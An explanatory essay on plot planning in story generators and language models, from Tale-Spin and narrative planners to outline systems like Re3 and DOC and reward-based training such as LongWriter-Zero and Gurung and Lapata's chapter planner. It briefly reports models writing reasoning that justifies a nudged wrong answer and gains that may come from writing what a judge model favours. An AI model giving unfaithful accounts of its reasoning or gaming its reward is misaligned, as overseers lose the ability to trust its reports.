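Some people accept that a language model has no goal but think it can still write as if it had one. *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, describes GPT as a simulator. The laws of physics have no destination, though they apply equally to a person walking home and a rock rolling downhill. In the same way, a model can produce the words of someone with firm aims without sharing them. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with three older ideas of AI that Janus argues do not fit GPT: an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that follows orders and an oracle that answers questions.

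On this view, the direction of a story depends on what kind of author the text suggests, which gives another explanation of drift. Suppose half of all comparable stories come from authors who know their ending, and authors who don't are four times as likely to write an aimless scene. After three aimless scenes, the odds are 64 to 1 that the author is improvising, so an accurate predictor will carry on improvising. An opening that reads like the work of a careful plotter should have the opposite effect.

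One objection is that imitating a skill requires some of the skill. A program that imitates a chess master has to find good moves, and one that imitates a mystery writer has to find a solution that fits the clues. If training hasn't taught the model to look ahead, a better opening will lead it to write in the style of a planned story without planning one.

Another objection is that the simulator itself might develop goals if pursuing them improved its predictions. Janus allows for this by limiting the claim to "inner-aligned" models, roughly those that really do what training rewarded, which is prediction.

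The description also fits the GPT-3 of 2022 better than current assistants, whose training goes beyond next-token prediction. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may add pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own earlier output. If the reward depends on the finished text, the second premise of the argument against goals no longer holds.

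### Writing the aim down first

Maar and colleagues call a plan implicit if it exists only in the model's internal activity and explicit if the model writes it out. A reasoning model writing a detective story can use its intermediate steps to decide who committed the crime.

Suppose the reasoning concludes that the niece is guilty and that the gloves are hers. That decision now precedes chapter one in the text. In the earlier formula, P(niece) rises from 0.3 to nearly 1 and stays there as long as the decision remains in the model's context and the model gives it enough weight. Sampling the word "gloves" no longer makes the butler the likely murderer. The model is still backward-looking in Riedl's sense, but the earlier text it draws on now includes the planned ending.

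Written reasoning would help with the path puzzle in the same way. A model that first wrote the route backward from 24 would need only one look-up per step and could then copy the numbers in the right order. Bachmann and Nagarajan see training on such intermediate steps as the most direct way around the failure, but they don't know how to do it for a task as loosely defined as writing a story. A program can generate the steps for a puzzle, but published novels rarely come with the author's notes.

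This also limits what the studies of internal activity can show. Jung and colleagues turned off the reasoning modes of the two models that had them, so their results concern how far a model can look ahead without writing out its reasoning first.

An aim the model writes down may still be a poor one, because it comes from the same probabilities as the prose. The murderer may be as conventional as Elias and his lighthouse. The written reasons for the choice may not be the real ones either. Maar and colleagues cite research in which models that had been nudged toward a wrong answer wrote reasoning to justify it. That is a serious problem in a medical diagnosis, but a reader of detective fiction has little reason to care why the model chose the niece, as long as the story follows through on the choice.

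A model that has chosen the murderer in a mystery can write toward that ending only while the choice remains in its input. If the program discards the model's reasoning after the first chapter, or the text outgrows the context window, the model has to infer the murderer from the remaining clues and may pick a different character.

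## Planning the plot before writing the prose

A program can keep the murderer's identity fixed in a mystery by planning the plot first and storing it separately from the story's text. Story generators did this for decades before anyone tried it with a language model.

### Goals for characters and goals for authors

The early program Tale-Spin gave goals only to its characters. Written by James Meehan in the 1970s as a doctoral student at Yale, it told animal fables by simulating a small world. According to *Story generation then and now*, by the narratologist Marie-Laure Ryan, the user picked a character and a need, such as hunger, and the program planned backward from the satisfied need to the present. It then carried out the plan one event at a time, recording what was true and what each character believed.

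In one of its stories, John Bear is hungry, walks to a bush, takes the blueberries and is less hungry. The story has a goal and no contradictions, but Ryan finds it boring because everything goes to plan. She argues that a failed or deceptive plan is more interesting, since the reader has to compare what a character intended with what happened. Meehan designed his world so that it could also produce the fable in which a fox gets a crow to sing and drop its cheese, but the program had no way to rank that story above the one about the blueberries. The fable also went wrong at first. Meehan had included a rule that characters eat any food they have, so the crow ate the cheese and the fox had nothing to do. He had to specify that the crow wasn't hungry.

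Universe, the soap-opera program with the goal "churn two lovers", planned around the author's goals instead. *Story Telling as Planning and Learning* (Lebowitz, 1985) describes the library of plot fragments it drew on. Each fragment lists its characters, the conditions they must meet, the author's goal it serves and a series of smaller goals. The fragment "forced-marriage", for example, needs a woman with a lover, a husband and an unpleasant parent-in-law.

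Given the goal of churning Neil and Liz, Universe chose that fragment and produced six events. Stephano threatens Liz, his son's wife. Liz tells Neil she doesn't love him. Marlena worries about Neil, and Daphne seduces him. Renee tries to kill Stephano, and Liz and her husband divorce. The last smaller goal was to reunite the lovers, but the program found no acceptable way to do it. When Lebowitz added a second goal, to bring Neil and Renee together, Universe made Renee the seducer, which served both goals, and had Alex attack Stephano.

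Lebowitz intended the stories to go on forever, so Universe told each one while still planning it and had little chance to go back. Every scene serves a goal, such as preserving romantic tension, but these goals "do not lead toward conclusions", according to the blog Grand Text Auto (2008). This approach suits a soap opera but not a detective story, which needs a solution.

Scott Turner's program Minstrel started from the most dramatic part of the plot. For the theme "Hasty Impulse Regretted", it had Lancelot see Andrea kissing Frederick, kill him out of jealousy, and then learn that he was her brother. To explain how Lancelot came to see the kiss, Minstrel adapted an episode from its memory in which a man walking his dog runs into an old friend. It replaced the dog with a horse that carries Lancelot into the woods. Ryan considers starting from the dramatic part closer to how authors work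 than Tale-Spin's strict chronological order.

### A four-action plan for the book of essence

Later story planners gave this backward reasoning a precise form. Riedl and Young (2014), in *Narrative Planning*, a paper first published in 2010, set out the version that much later work builds on. A precondition is a fact that must be true before an action can happen, and an effect is a fact that the action changes. Applying an action updates the story state:

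new state = (old state − facts the action removes) + facts the action adds

A causal link connects two actions when the first produces a fact that the second needs.

Suppose that nobody has burned Ragnar's library and that the book of essence is inside, behind a locked door. Ragnar and the key are in the village. The story must end with Ragnar holding the book, and the planner has these four actions available:

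| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Take the key | Ragnar and the key are in the village | Ragnar has the key |
| Walk to the library | Ragnar is in the village | Ragnar is at the library and no longer in the village |
| Unlock the door | Ragnar is at the library and has the key | The door is open |
| Take the book | Ragnar is at the library, the door is open and the book is inside | Ragnar has the book |

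The planner starts from the ending:

1. Ragnar must have the book. Taking the book has that effect, so the planner adds this action and links it to the ending.
2. Taking the book has three preconditions. The book is already inside. The door isn't open, so the planner adds unlocking it. Ragnar isn't at the library, so it adds the walk.
3. Unlocking the door also needs Ragnar at the library, and the same walk provides that. It needs the key too, so the planner adds taking the key.
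4. Ragnar and the key are both in the village at the start, so no precondition is left unsatisfied.
5. The planner checks whether any action undoes a fact that another one needs. The walk takes Ragnar out of the village, where the key is, so he must take the key before he leaves.

Read forward, the plan is to take the key, walk to the library, unlock the door and take the book.

An action enters this plan only if the ending or a later action needs one of its effects, so the plot always has a direction. In the AI Dungeon game, Ragnar tried to fly for no reason and nothing came of it. The planner would include a flight only if, say, the library were at the top of a tower. It also can't have Ragnar unlock the door without the key. A planner therefore prevents both lack of direction and self-contradiction, but only for the facts that somebody has encoded, so the prose could still change a detail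 that nobody encoded, such as the color of Ragnar's eyes.

Some evidence suggests that readers follow stories through links of this kind. Riedl and Young cite a 1985 study in which people were more likely to remember an event if it belonged to a causal chain leading to the outcome. Cardona-Rivera, Jhala and colleagues write in *The Story So Far on Narrative Planning* that several experiments have found that a plan's structure can predict how people answer questions about why an event happened or what made it possible.

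The main limitation is the table of actions. Ragnar can't bribe a librarian or climb through a window unless a programmer has written out that action with its preconditions and effects, and a novel would need thousands of such entries. The planner also stops as soon as it finds a valid sequence, so it doesn't put obstacles in Ragnar's way. In the four-action plan he gets the book without difficulty, just as John Bear gets the blueberries.

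### Why the princess locks herself in the tower

Riedl and Young identified a different problem with ordinary planners, which treat characters as if they were all working together to produce the author's ending. If an author wants a story to end with a princess locked in a tower and a king dead, the planner may have the princess kill the king and then lock herself in. This plan reaches the ending, but the princess has no reason to do either thing.

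Their planner, IPOCL, requires every deliberate action to serve a goal that the character holds, and the plan must show what gave the character that goal. In a better version of the story, the princess and a knight fall in love, the king proposes, and she refuses. He locks her in the tower, and the knight kills him. No character wants both the princess locked up and the king dead, and the king only wants to punish her after she refuses him, halfway through. In The Gradient, Riedl describes his system Fabulist, which uses this kind of planner to plan the events, then selects which ones to tell and turns them into sentences with templates.

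To test the idea, Riedl and Young gave an ordinary planner and IPOCL the same fairy-tale world and ending, in which King Jafar has married Jasmine and the genie is dead. In the ordinary planner's story, Aladdin kills a dragon, gives its magic lamp to the king and later kills the genie, all without explanation. In IPOCL's story, the king falls in love first and orders Aladdin to fetch the lamp, and Aladdin kills the genie because it appears threatening.

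Thirty-two computer science students each read one of the stories. They rated possible answers to questions such as why Aladdin killed the dragon, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). An established model of reading comprehension predicted which answers should seem good. Readers of IPOCL's story rated the predicted good answers 3.20 on average, compared with 2.99 for the other story. They rated the predicted poor answers 1.19, compared with 1.30. Only the difference for poor answers was statistically significant, though the other came close.

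The differences are small, and the study's design makes them hard to interpret. IPOCL's story was longer and included sentences such as "Aladdin wants the genie to die", so readers may have read the characters' motives instead of inferring them. Riedl and Young acknowledge both problems but expect the result would hold without them. They tested only one story from each planner and measured understanding, not enjoyment.

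The special planner may not have been necessary either. *Narrative Planning: Compilations to Classical Planning* (2014), a reply, shows that an ordinary planner can give characters consistent intentions, and do it faster, if someone restates the problem for it. Most later story planners still require characters to have reasons for what they do.

IPOCL can't generate a story in which a character fails to achieve a goal, which rules out most tragedy and much comedy. Later planners removed this restriction. Stephen Ware's planner allows conflict, and its plans can include actions that characters intend but never carry out. Another planner, HeadSpace, gives characters mistaken beliefs. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues illustrate this with a *Star Wars* comic in which Han Solo hides his ship in what he thinks is a cave but is actually the inside of a giant worm. A planner that chose the safest route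 would never send him there, but the author does so to create suspense.

In that example, the ending, "Ragnar has the book", is a fact about the story's world that a planner can check, whereas a narrative goal, such as making the reader afraid that Ragnar will lose the book, concerns someone outside that world. The planner Suspenser tries to produce such effects by choosing which events to tell, and Cardona-Rivera and colleagues report that several studies with human readers support its predictions.

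### Asking a language model for the preconditions

A language model contains a great deal of information about what actions require. *Neural Story Planning* (Ye, Cui and colleagues, 2022) uses this information in place of hand-written actions. Its planner still works backward from an ending, but it gets each precondition by prompting GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

The main example ends with "Sally shot John". For each event, the program can request six kinds of information: what item the character needs, where the character must be, what condition the item must be in, how the event became possible, what happened earlier between the characters, and the reason for the event. Sally needs a gun, and the gun must be loaded. The program then requests an event that would meet each requirement, such as buying the gun at a store, and repeats the process for that event. It stops when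 every precondition is satisfied.

GPT-J's most probable answer was often useless. Asked what John needs to clean a table, it preferred "nothing" to "cleaning cloth", because "nothing" is a common answer to many questions. The researchers corrected for this by dividing two probabilities:

score = P(answer | this question) / P(answer | questions of this kind)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "nothing" has a probability of 0.20 after this question and 0.25 after questions of this kind in general. Its score is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8. If "cleaning cloth" has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.005, its score is 0.04 / 0.005 = 8, so it is chosen even though it is less probable.

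In the finished plot, Sally walks to a store, buys a gun, drives home and loads it. John drives to his own home and then to hers. They argue, and she shoots him. Most of this clearly leads to the ending, but Sally buys and loads the gun before the argument that is supposed to explain the shooting, so a reader would probably conclude that she had planned the murder. The order comes from a rule that puts quarrels late, on the theory that they are often a culmination.

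The method also gives up part of the older guarantee. The program doesn't track facts that an event makes false, so Ragnar's story could have him leave the village before he takes the key. Ye and colleagues defend this by arguing that a language model may miss preconditions anyway, and that readers can fill in small gaps.

The planner was tested on 50 story titles. GPT-J wrote an ending for each title, so the planner didn't have to. GPT-3 then judged which earlier event, if any, had made each event possible. It found one for 85.7 percent of the planner's events, compared with 71.4 percent when GPT-J wrote the whole plot. The best of the three other systems scored 76.7 percent.

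The measure favors a planner that works only by adding enabling events. Human stories scored slightly lower than the planner, at 85.4 percent, probably because people leave out obvious steps. The judge was also unreliable. It was right 78 percent of the time in a check on human stories, half of which had an event swapped in from elsewhere. No readers took part, and the plots averaged only about four sentences. In one of them, John drives to a traffic jam in order to drive safely through it. Both events lead to the ending, but there is no apparent reason for anyone to want that ending.

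The planner records which condition each event satisfies, so a person can look up why any event is in the plot. This gives it one advantage over the program by Castricato and colleagues, which also wrote stories backward.

### From keywords to outlines

Most systems built on language models use a looser plan, written in ordinary language and without causal links. The Gradient describes two early examples. In 2018 Angela Fan and colleagues trained a model to expand a one-sentence description into a story. Plan-and-Write, from 2019, generated a series of keywords and then used each one to guide part of the story. For Ragnar, the keywords might be "village", "key", "library" and "book". A sensible sequence of keywords makes a sensible story more likely, but the list doesn't specify that the key opens the library. Plan-and-Write's stories were also only about five sentences long.

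Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Re3*, applied the idea to stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. Their system ran on GPT-3 and needed no human help after the opening premise. It had four stages:

1. Plan. GPT-3 expands the premise into a setting, up to three characters and an outline with three points.
2. Draft. For each point, GPT-3 writes four passages of 256 tokens. The prompt for each passage contains the relevant character notes, the outline points already covered, a summary of recent events, the current outline point and the last passage word for word.
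3. Rewrite. GPT-3 produces several versions of each passage, and two smaller models rank them. One estimates whether the passage follows from the previous text, and the other whether it fits the outline point.
4. Edit. The program extracts facts about each character, such as age or occupation, and compares them with the facts it has stored. If two conflict, it has GPT-3 correct the new passage.

The smaller models learned to rank from examples. The coherence model was trained on passages from human stories, some followed by their real continuation and others by text from elsewhere in the same story or from a different one, and it learned to tell the two apart. The outline and the ranking are meant to give the story direction, while the edits address contradictions.

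Human judges compared Re3's stories with stories of similar length by GPT-3. GPT-3 wrote each story in one continuous draft, working from the premise and as much of the preceding text as fit. A second comparison used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human stories. The table gives the percentage of stories that the judges described in each way, with Re3 first.

| Compared with | Coherent plot | Relevant to the premise | Interesting |
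|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.0 vs. 45.7 | 64.0 vs. 44.0 | 54.3 vs. 45.0 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3 | 60.0 vs. 48.7 | 65.3 vs. 49.3 | 53.7 vs. 52.7 |

The gains in coherence and relevance are statistically significant, but the gains in interest are not. Compared with the fine-tuned model, planning made almost no difference to how interesting the stories were. Relevance was measured against the premise, which comes at the beginning, so the gain doesn't show that the stories built toward their endings. Re3 ended its stories abruptly. After the last planned passage, GPT-3 filled in whatever text would connect the story to the words "The End."

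### A more detailed outline, and a way to enforce it

Many of Re3's stories left out parts of their three-point outlines, and some had long passages that didn't fit the surrounding text. Re3's editing stage had not significantly improved the stories. In the follow-up system, *DOC*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022) therefore dropped the editing and put more work into the outline.

DOC expands each point of the outline into smaller events, usually two or three, and then expands those again. For each new event, GPT-3 generates several candidates, and the program discards any that repeat other parts of the outline. For the first event under a point, it keeps the candidate closest in meaning to that point. For later events, it uses a model trained to detect events that are out of order. It also assigns a setting and characters to every event and records how the characters have changed. For example,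 if Lisa has been looking for a cure for her mother's cancer, the notes for a later scene can include what the outline has since revealed about her.

More detail gives the prose more to ignore, so DOC adds a controller. This is a small language model that estimates, for each possible next word, how likely it is that the passage still matches the current event. The program combines this estimate, M, with the main model's probability:

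adjusted probability ∝ P(word) · M(word)^λ

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1, and λ is the strength of the control. Suppose the event is "Ragnar reaches the library", the text so far is "He set off toward the", and M is 0.8 for "library" and 0.2 for the other two words.

| Next word | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tavern | 60% | 37.5% | 15% |
| library | 20% | 50% | 80% |
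| river | 20% | 12.5% | 5% |

Too much control makes the text narrow and repetitive, so DOC starts each event with the control strength, λ, at 0 and raises it with every new piece of text until the event seems complete. Ragnar can visit the tavern at first, but the longer he stays there, the more strongly DOC steers the text toward the library.

At first, the controller learned to approve any passage that started on topic, even if a longer passage later wandered off. The researchers then created passages that begin with the right event and switch partway through to another part of the same story, and trained the controller to reject them from the switch onward. They also created passages that start off track and recover, so that it would learn to favor text that returns to the right event. Researchers have rarely trained a model specifically to detect drift.

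Human judges rated more of DOC's passages than Re3's as having a coherent plot (by 22.5 percentage points), being faithful to the outline (28.2 points) and being interesting (20.7 points). Re3 had shown no clear gain in interest over ordinary GPT-3. Tests without the detailed outline or without the controller indicated that both were important.

To make the ratings less noisy, the researchers had judges read passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words covering the same outline point, not the whole stories, which averaged about 3,500 words. The ratings therefore measure whether the prose followed its plan, which is useful only if the plan is good. They don't measure whether an ending made good use of what came before.

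### Dividing the work among agents

Later systems split planning and writing into more specialized tasks. Dramatron, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, expands a one-sentence premise into characters, a scene-by-scene plot, locations and dialogue. A playwright can rewrite the result at each level before the program goes on to the next, so a person can supply the goal. DOC also lets people change the outline, and users strongly preferred it to Re3 for this kind of control.

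Agents' Room, from 2024, divides the tasks among separate agents, which are language models with different instructions. Some plan the conflict, characters, setting and plot, while others write the parts of the story, from exposition through climax to resolution. All of them share their notes. This division guarantees that some agent is responsible for writing a climax, but whether the earlier parts prepare for it depends on the shared plan. Unlike Agents' Room, ConWriter rejects any scene that fails its conditions.

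### What goes wrong with an outline

Uneven pacing is a common problem because outlines seldom show how much space an event deserves. Re3 gave every outline point four passages, regardless of its scope. DOC is more flexible and moves on when its ranking models indicate that an event is complete, but an important event can be complete and still underdeveloped. "Lisa finally finds a cure" could be the climax of a story, and the program might treat it as finished after one paragraph in a laboratory.

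A model given an outline can also write later events too soon, as sometimes happened when Re3's prompts included future plot points. In a detective story, that could reveal the murderer several chapters early. DOC reduces the problem, but doesn't eliminate it, by including only the next event in the prompt and relying on the controller to keep the text on the current one.

The outline may also be as conventional as the prose, and the way DOC selects events could make this worse. None of its filters favors memorable events. It chooses the event closest in meaning to its outline point, or the one in the most expected position, which should make the plot orderly but also works against surprises.

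A person can supply the missing idea in the prompt. Ryan points out that people rarely ask a language model for just any story. They ask for one about, say, a politician's revenge, and revenge already implies an ending. When she asked ChatGPT for a 200,000-word story about a woman who has affairs and kills herself, it responded with an offer to write an outline and questions about the characters, period and setting. She felt she was being asked to do part of the creative work. Her impressions come from informal experiments, and current models may well respond differently, but the examples illustrate how easily the narrative goal of a generated story can come from the prompt.

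### Changing the plan while writing

All these systems are built on the assumption that the important decisions should come before the prose. Many writers work differently, and a good argument for doing so is that an outline is short and leaves out most of what a scene will contain. A writer who adds a locked drawer to make a detective's room more convincing may then think of a way to use it that solves the mystery better than the planned ending. A program that always steers back to the outline would miss that solution.

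Improvisation alone isn't enough. AI Dungeon generated a scene in which the book of essence burned, but didn't develop it further. The game lacked a second step that would go back and connect such inventions to the rest of the story.

Mexica, a 2001 program by Rafael Pérez y Pérez and Mike Sharples, has such a step. It alternates between engagement and reflection. During engagement, it compares the story so far with a library of earlier stories and adds an interesting continuation, which may not fit the existing events. During reflection, it works backward, revising the new material and adding actions to link it to the rest. In Ragnar's story, engagement might add a fire that burns the book, and reflection might then add a rival who had a reason to set it, which would make the unplanned fire part of a plot.

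Some systems based on language models also start writing before the plan is complete. RecurrentGPT has no fixed ending, while DOME starts with a rough outline of the whole story and works out the details of each part when it reaches it, based on the text already written. This lets later chapters respond to earlier ones while the story keeps its overall direction.

A planner can also change the beginning to suit the ending. In Riedl's dissertation, also called *Narrative Planning*, an author can leave some facts about the starting world undecided, and the planner settles them when the plot requires it. If the author hasn't specified who holds the key to Ragnar's library, the planner can give it to the guard and make him part of the story. Novelists make similar changes when they revise. A program that shows each page to a reader as it writes can't do this, because once a page has placed the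 key in the village, the program can't later decide that the guard had it from the start.

If a program may revise the plan whenever the prose departs from it, the plan will always match the prose and will no longer guide it. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues describe a compromise that some story planners offer. The story's author specifies the ending and a few situations the story must pass through, and the planner chooses everything in between.

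## Training models to write long stories

Instead of guiding a model with an outline as it writes, researchers can change the model itself through further training. They have done this to make models write at length and, less often, to make them write toward a goal. These are separate skills, since a model can learn to produce 10,000 words without learning to prepare for an ending.

### Why models stopped at 2,000 words

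In 2024 the leading language models could process more than 100,000 tokens of input, but they seldom wrote more than about 2,000 words, even when a user requested 10,000. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced this limit to fine-tuning. A model trains on whole books at first, but it learns to answer requests from a much smaller set of examples, in which nearly all the answers are short.

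To test this explanation, they fine-tuned GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, three times on a set of 180,000 examples, each time removing every answer above a different length limit.

| Longest answer in training | Examples kept | Longest answer the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

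Raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 words restored less than 2 percent of the examples and doubled the length of the longest answers.

Bai and colleagues tried using human writing as a source of longer examples. They took long texts from the web and other training data and had a model invent a request that each text might answer. Using 6,000 of these pairs for training didn't lengthen the trained model's answers. The researchers blame messy web pages and unnatural requests, so the result isn't evidence against using well-chosen books.

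Training on generated examples worked better. A program called AgentWrite had GPT-4o plan a text as a list of paragraphs, each with a main point and a length of 200 to 1,000 words. GPT-4o then wrote the paragraphs in order, with all the earlier ones in its input. This raised GPT-4o's longest output from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. The researchers used AgentWrite to answer 6,000 requests and added the results to the ordinary training examples. They also gave every token the same weight in training. If they had weighted every answer equally instead, a word in a 10,000-word answer would have counted a hundredth as much as a word in a 100-word one. The resulting models could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words in a single answer.

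To check that these texts were more than a series of unrelated passages, the researchers measured how well other models could predict them. Prediction improved toward the end, which suggests that the later parts depend on the earlier ones. But the test doesn't measure whether a text is heading toward a goal. Repetition also makes a text easier to predict, and AgentWrite's texts sometimes restated earlier paragraphs.

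Some current models, such as Claude Fable 5, can write far more than this in one reply, but not every strong model writes as much as the user requests. The tests for *POLARIS* included requests for stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 109 percent of the requested length, GPT-5.4 wrote 94 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 57 percent.

### Rewarding length, quality and format

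A model trained on GPT-4o's texts picks up GPT-4o's habits. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own texts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

Their algorithm, called group relative policy optimization or GRPO, compares several answers to the same request. Each answer gets an advantage, A, which depends on its reward, r, and on the rewards of the whole group:

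A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four stories receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the tokens of the last two stories more probable and those of the first two less probable.

LongWriter-Zero combines three rewards:

- **Length.** Another model estimates a suitable range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A text in the range earns 1. A shorter text earns its length divided by the lower limit, so 1,350 words earn 0.5. Above the range, the reward falls steadily to 0.
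- **Writing.** A model that learned from pairs of texts, with human labels for the better one, scores the overall quality.
- **Format.** The output must consist of one block of reasoning and one answer, and it loses points for repeated content.

The program calculates an advantage for each reward and averages the three, so that no reward dominates just because its numbers are larger.

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-32B, trained it further on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, and then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning with outputs of up to 14,000 tokens. The resulting model scored 1,447 on their own test, which rates models by comparing their answers in pairs. A version without the additional training on books scored 1,221, and a version that also lacked the reasoning scored 668. The same book-trained starting model scored 971 when it was given ordinary fine-tuning on long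 examples instead of reinforcement learning.

The judge in that test was Qwen2.5-72B, which the researchers had also adapted to provide the writing reward. Some of the gain may come from learning to write what that model scores highly. GPT-4.1 and human readers also preferred LongWriter-Zero to the other models they compared it with, though the human readers judged more comparisons to be ties.

One of the sample outputs is a 400-word ghost story. The model's reasoning contains a plan in which the narrator returns to a childhood home to collect an heirloom, and the ghost is the narrator's mother, who died giving birth to the narrator. The story follows this plan and builds toward the mother's appearance. But in the first paragraph the narrator remembers her humming lullabies and rocking the narrator to sleep, which is impossible if she died in childbirth. The plan gave the story a direction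 but didn't prevent a contradiction within two paragraphs, and none of the three rewards checks specifically for contradictions.

### Rewarding steps toward a wedding

Researchers had tried rewarding models for moving a story toward a goal several years earlier. In *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping* (2018), Tambwekar, Dhuliawala, Riedl and colleagues trained a recurrent network to end its plots with a chosen kind of event, either falling in love or getting married. The network learned from summaries of films with soap-opera plots and wrote each event as a subject, a verb, an object and one further noun.

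The simplest reward would be a point for every plot that ends in a wedding. But only about a quarter of the plots in the test collection did so, and a network that rarely earns a reward has little to learn from. The researchers therefore rewarded every verb according to how close it usually comes to a wedding in existing plots. For a verb v, the main part of the reward is

distance score(v) = log Σ (length of the plot − number of events between v and the wedding)

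where the sum covers all plots in which v comes before a wedding.

Suppose the collection has just two such plots, one with 8 events and one with 10. "Meet" comes 2 events before the wedding in the shorter plot and 3 before it in the longer, so its score is log(6 + 7) = 2.56. "Leave" comes 6 and 8 events before, so its score is log(2 + 2) = 1.39. The network gets a larger reward for having two characters meet than for having one leave. Because the score is a sum, a common verb can score high even if it never comes close to a wedding. The full reward has a second factor for how often the verb comes before a wedding, at any distance.

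The network could still have jumped straight to the wedding, so the researchers sorted the verbs into groups by reward and, during training, required each new verb to come from the next group up. Averaged over the two goals, the trained network reached the chosen ending in 93.8 percent of its plots, compared with 37.7 percent before this training. Training with the reward but without the groups lowered the rate to 19.9 percent.

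People then turned only five plots from each network into plain sentences for 150 readers to rate. The readers found the order of events more plausible in the trained network's plots than in the untrained network's, and were more likely to agree that the trained network's stories followed a single plot. They didn't find these stories significantly better or more enjoyable.

Tambwekar and colleagues print one sample plot, for which the goal was a verb from the group for falling in love. A cousin dies, Alexander meets a woman, a gathering disperses to Hawaii, and somebody robs a pack. The last line is "They adored the party." Nobody falls in love, but the plot counts as a success because "adored" belongs to the target group of verbs.

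### Rewarding a plan for the next chapter

A verb is a crude goal for a story, but nobody has a formula for a good chapter. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) instead uses chapters from published novels as the standard.

Their method involves two copies of the same model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. One copy reasons about the story and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter, and the other turns the plan into prose. Only the planner receives further training. Both copies see the following information:

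- a sketch of the whole book
- a summary of the chapters so far
- notes on the three main characters
- the full text of the previous chapter
- a short synopsis of the next chapter, on average 7.4 percent of its length

The planner reasons from these notes. In an example from *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which reuses the task, the notes describe a character named Rose as rebellious and sarcastic, and the model reasons from that description to what she will do.

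The reward depends on whether the plan makes the real next chapter easier to predict:

improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100

If the real chapter has a perplexity of 20 without the plan and 19.7 with it, the improvement is 1.5 percent. The plan scores 0 if the improvement is below 0.05 percent, 0.5 if it is at least 0.05 but below 1 percent, 0.9 if it is from 1 to 2 percent, and 1 if it is higher.

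The synopsis for one chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods* says that Peter tells Carl his son is missing. In the real chapter, Peter's voice comes "through the wires", and Carl has hardly ever spoken to him before. A plan in which Peter phones Carl and the two barely know each other should make those sentences more probable, while a plan in which Peter runs to Carl's door probably wouldn't.

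The data came from 30 books published in 2024 or later, so the models' earlier training was unlikely to have included them. Of these, 22 provided 1,004 chapters for training. Before training, the average plan made the real chapter 0.06 percent harder to predict. Afterward, the average improvement on the test books ranged from 0.6 percent for historical fiction to 1.7 percent for science fiction.

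People who worked in creative writing then compared generated chapters in pairs. The table gives the percentage who preferred the chapter based on the trained planner.

| Quality | Against no plan | Against an untrained planner |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | 52.9 | 62.5 |
| Characters | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| Development | 52.9 | 66.7 |
| Creativity | 81.2 | 70.6 |
| Language | 80.0 | 58.8 |
| Overall | 76.5 | 64.7 |

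Chapters written with the trained planner were more creative and better written than chapters written without a plan, but the planner hardly affected the plot, which is odd for a method that trains a model to plan. This may be chance, since there were only 20 comparisons for each pair of methods, and 13 wins out of 17 would give 76.5 percent. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapter to any generated one.

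Gurung and Lapata's method assumes that a plan that helps predict the real chapter will also help write a good new one. The evidence for this is positive but modest, with a correlation of 0.33 between improvement in prediction and readers' preferences over 60 judgments. A plan for an equally good but different chapter receives little or no reward. The reward is also averaged over every token of the chapter, so a plan may receive as much reward for helping predict the setting as for preparing a later event.

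The method doesn't require the model to find a narrative goal either, because the sketch covers the whole published book, including its ending, and the synopsis gives the next step. The planner learns to fill in a step toward an ending that a novelist has already chosen. This is still useful, since many outline systems need that skill.

### Judging a plan by the texts it leads to

Another way to reward a plan is to write the text and judge the result. *SuperWriter* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) first used GPT-4o to produce 4,000 texts in three stages: planning, drafting paragraph by paragraph, and revising. Each stage included written reasoning. *SuperWriter* then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the 12,000 resulting examples, so that the model could do in three steps what took GPT-4o 30 to 40.

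Next, the model wrote 5 plans for each request, 4 drafts from each plan and 3 revisions of each draft, for a total of 60 finished texts per request. A language model scored these texts, and the program converted their ranking into points, from +2 for the best sixth to −2 for the worst sixth. Each draft's score was the average of its revisions' points, and each plan's score was the average of its drafts' scores. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the best plans, drafts and revisions to the worst.

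This is a promising way to train foresight, because early decisions are scored by what comes much later. If a plan puts a locked drawer in chapter three and most of the stories written from it make good use of the drawer, the plan scores well. But this stage of training added only 0.04 points to the model's score on a ten-point scale, while the earlier fine-tuning added 1.04. The requests also covered many kinds of writing besides fiction, and the judge scored general qualities, not endings.

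Later results are mixed. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026) compared seven writing systems on a very small sample. SuperWriter ranked first for creativity, but writing without a plan ranked first for clarity and coherence under one of the two scoring schemes.

### Rewards designed for fiction

The most complete reward for stories in this group of studies is the one in *POLARIS*. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reads each story and scores it as follows:

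score = merits − faults + bonus − penalty

A story can gain up to 100 points for merits, including narrative arc and depth of character, and lose up to 151 for faults, including inconsistency, predictability and structural drift. Contradiction and lack of direction therefore both lower the reward, although the judge decides what counts as either.

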